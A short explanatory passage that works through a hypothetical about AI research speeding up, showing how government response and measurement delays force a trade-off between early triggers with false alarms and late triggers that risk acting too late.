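Suppose that AI research at ten times today's speed would be too fast to control, that its speed doubles every six months, and that governments need a year to respond. They would have to start responding when research reached 2.5 times today's speed. If confirming the measurement takes another six months, the trigger has to be 1.25 times today's speed. A rise that small could easily come from extra staff and computers, so this trigger would sometimes slow development unnecessarily. If governments waited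 until AI surpassed people at everything, they would have fewer false alarms, but research might pass ten times today's speed before they acted.
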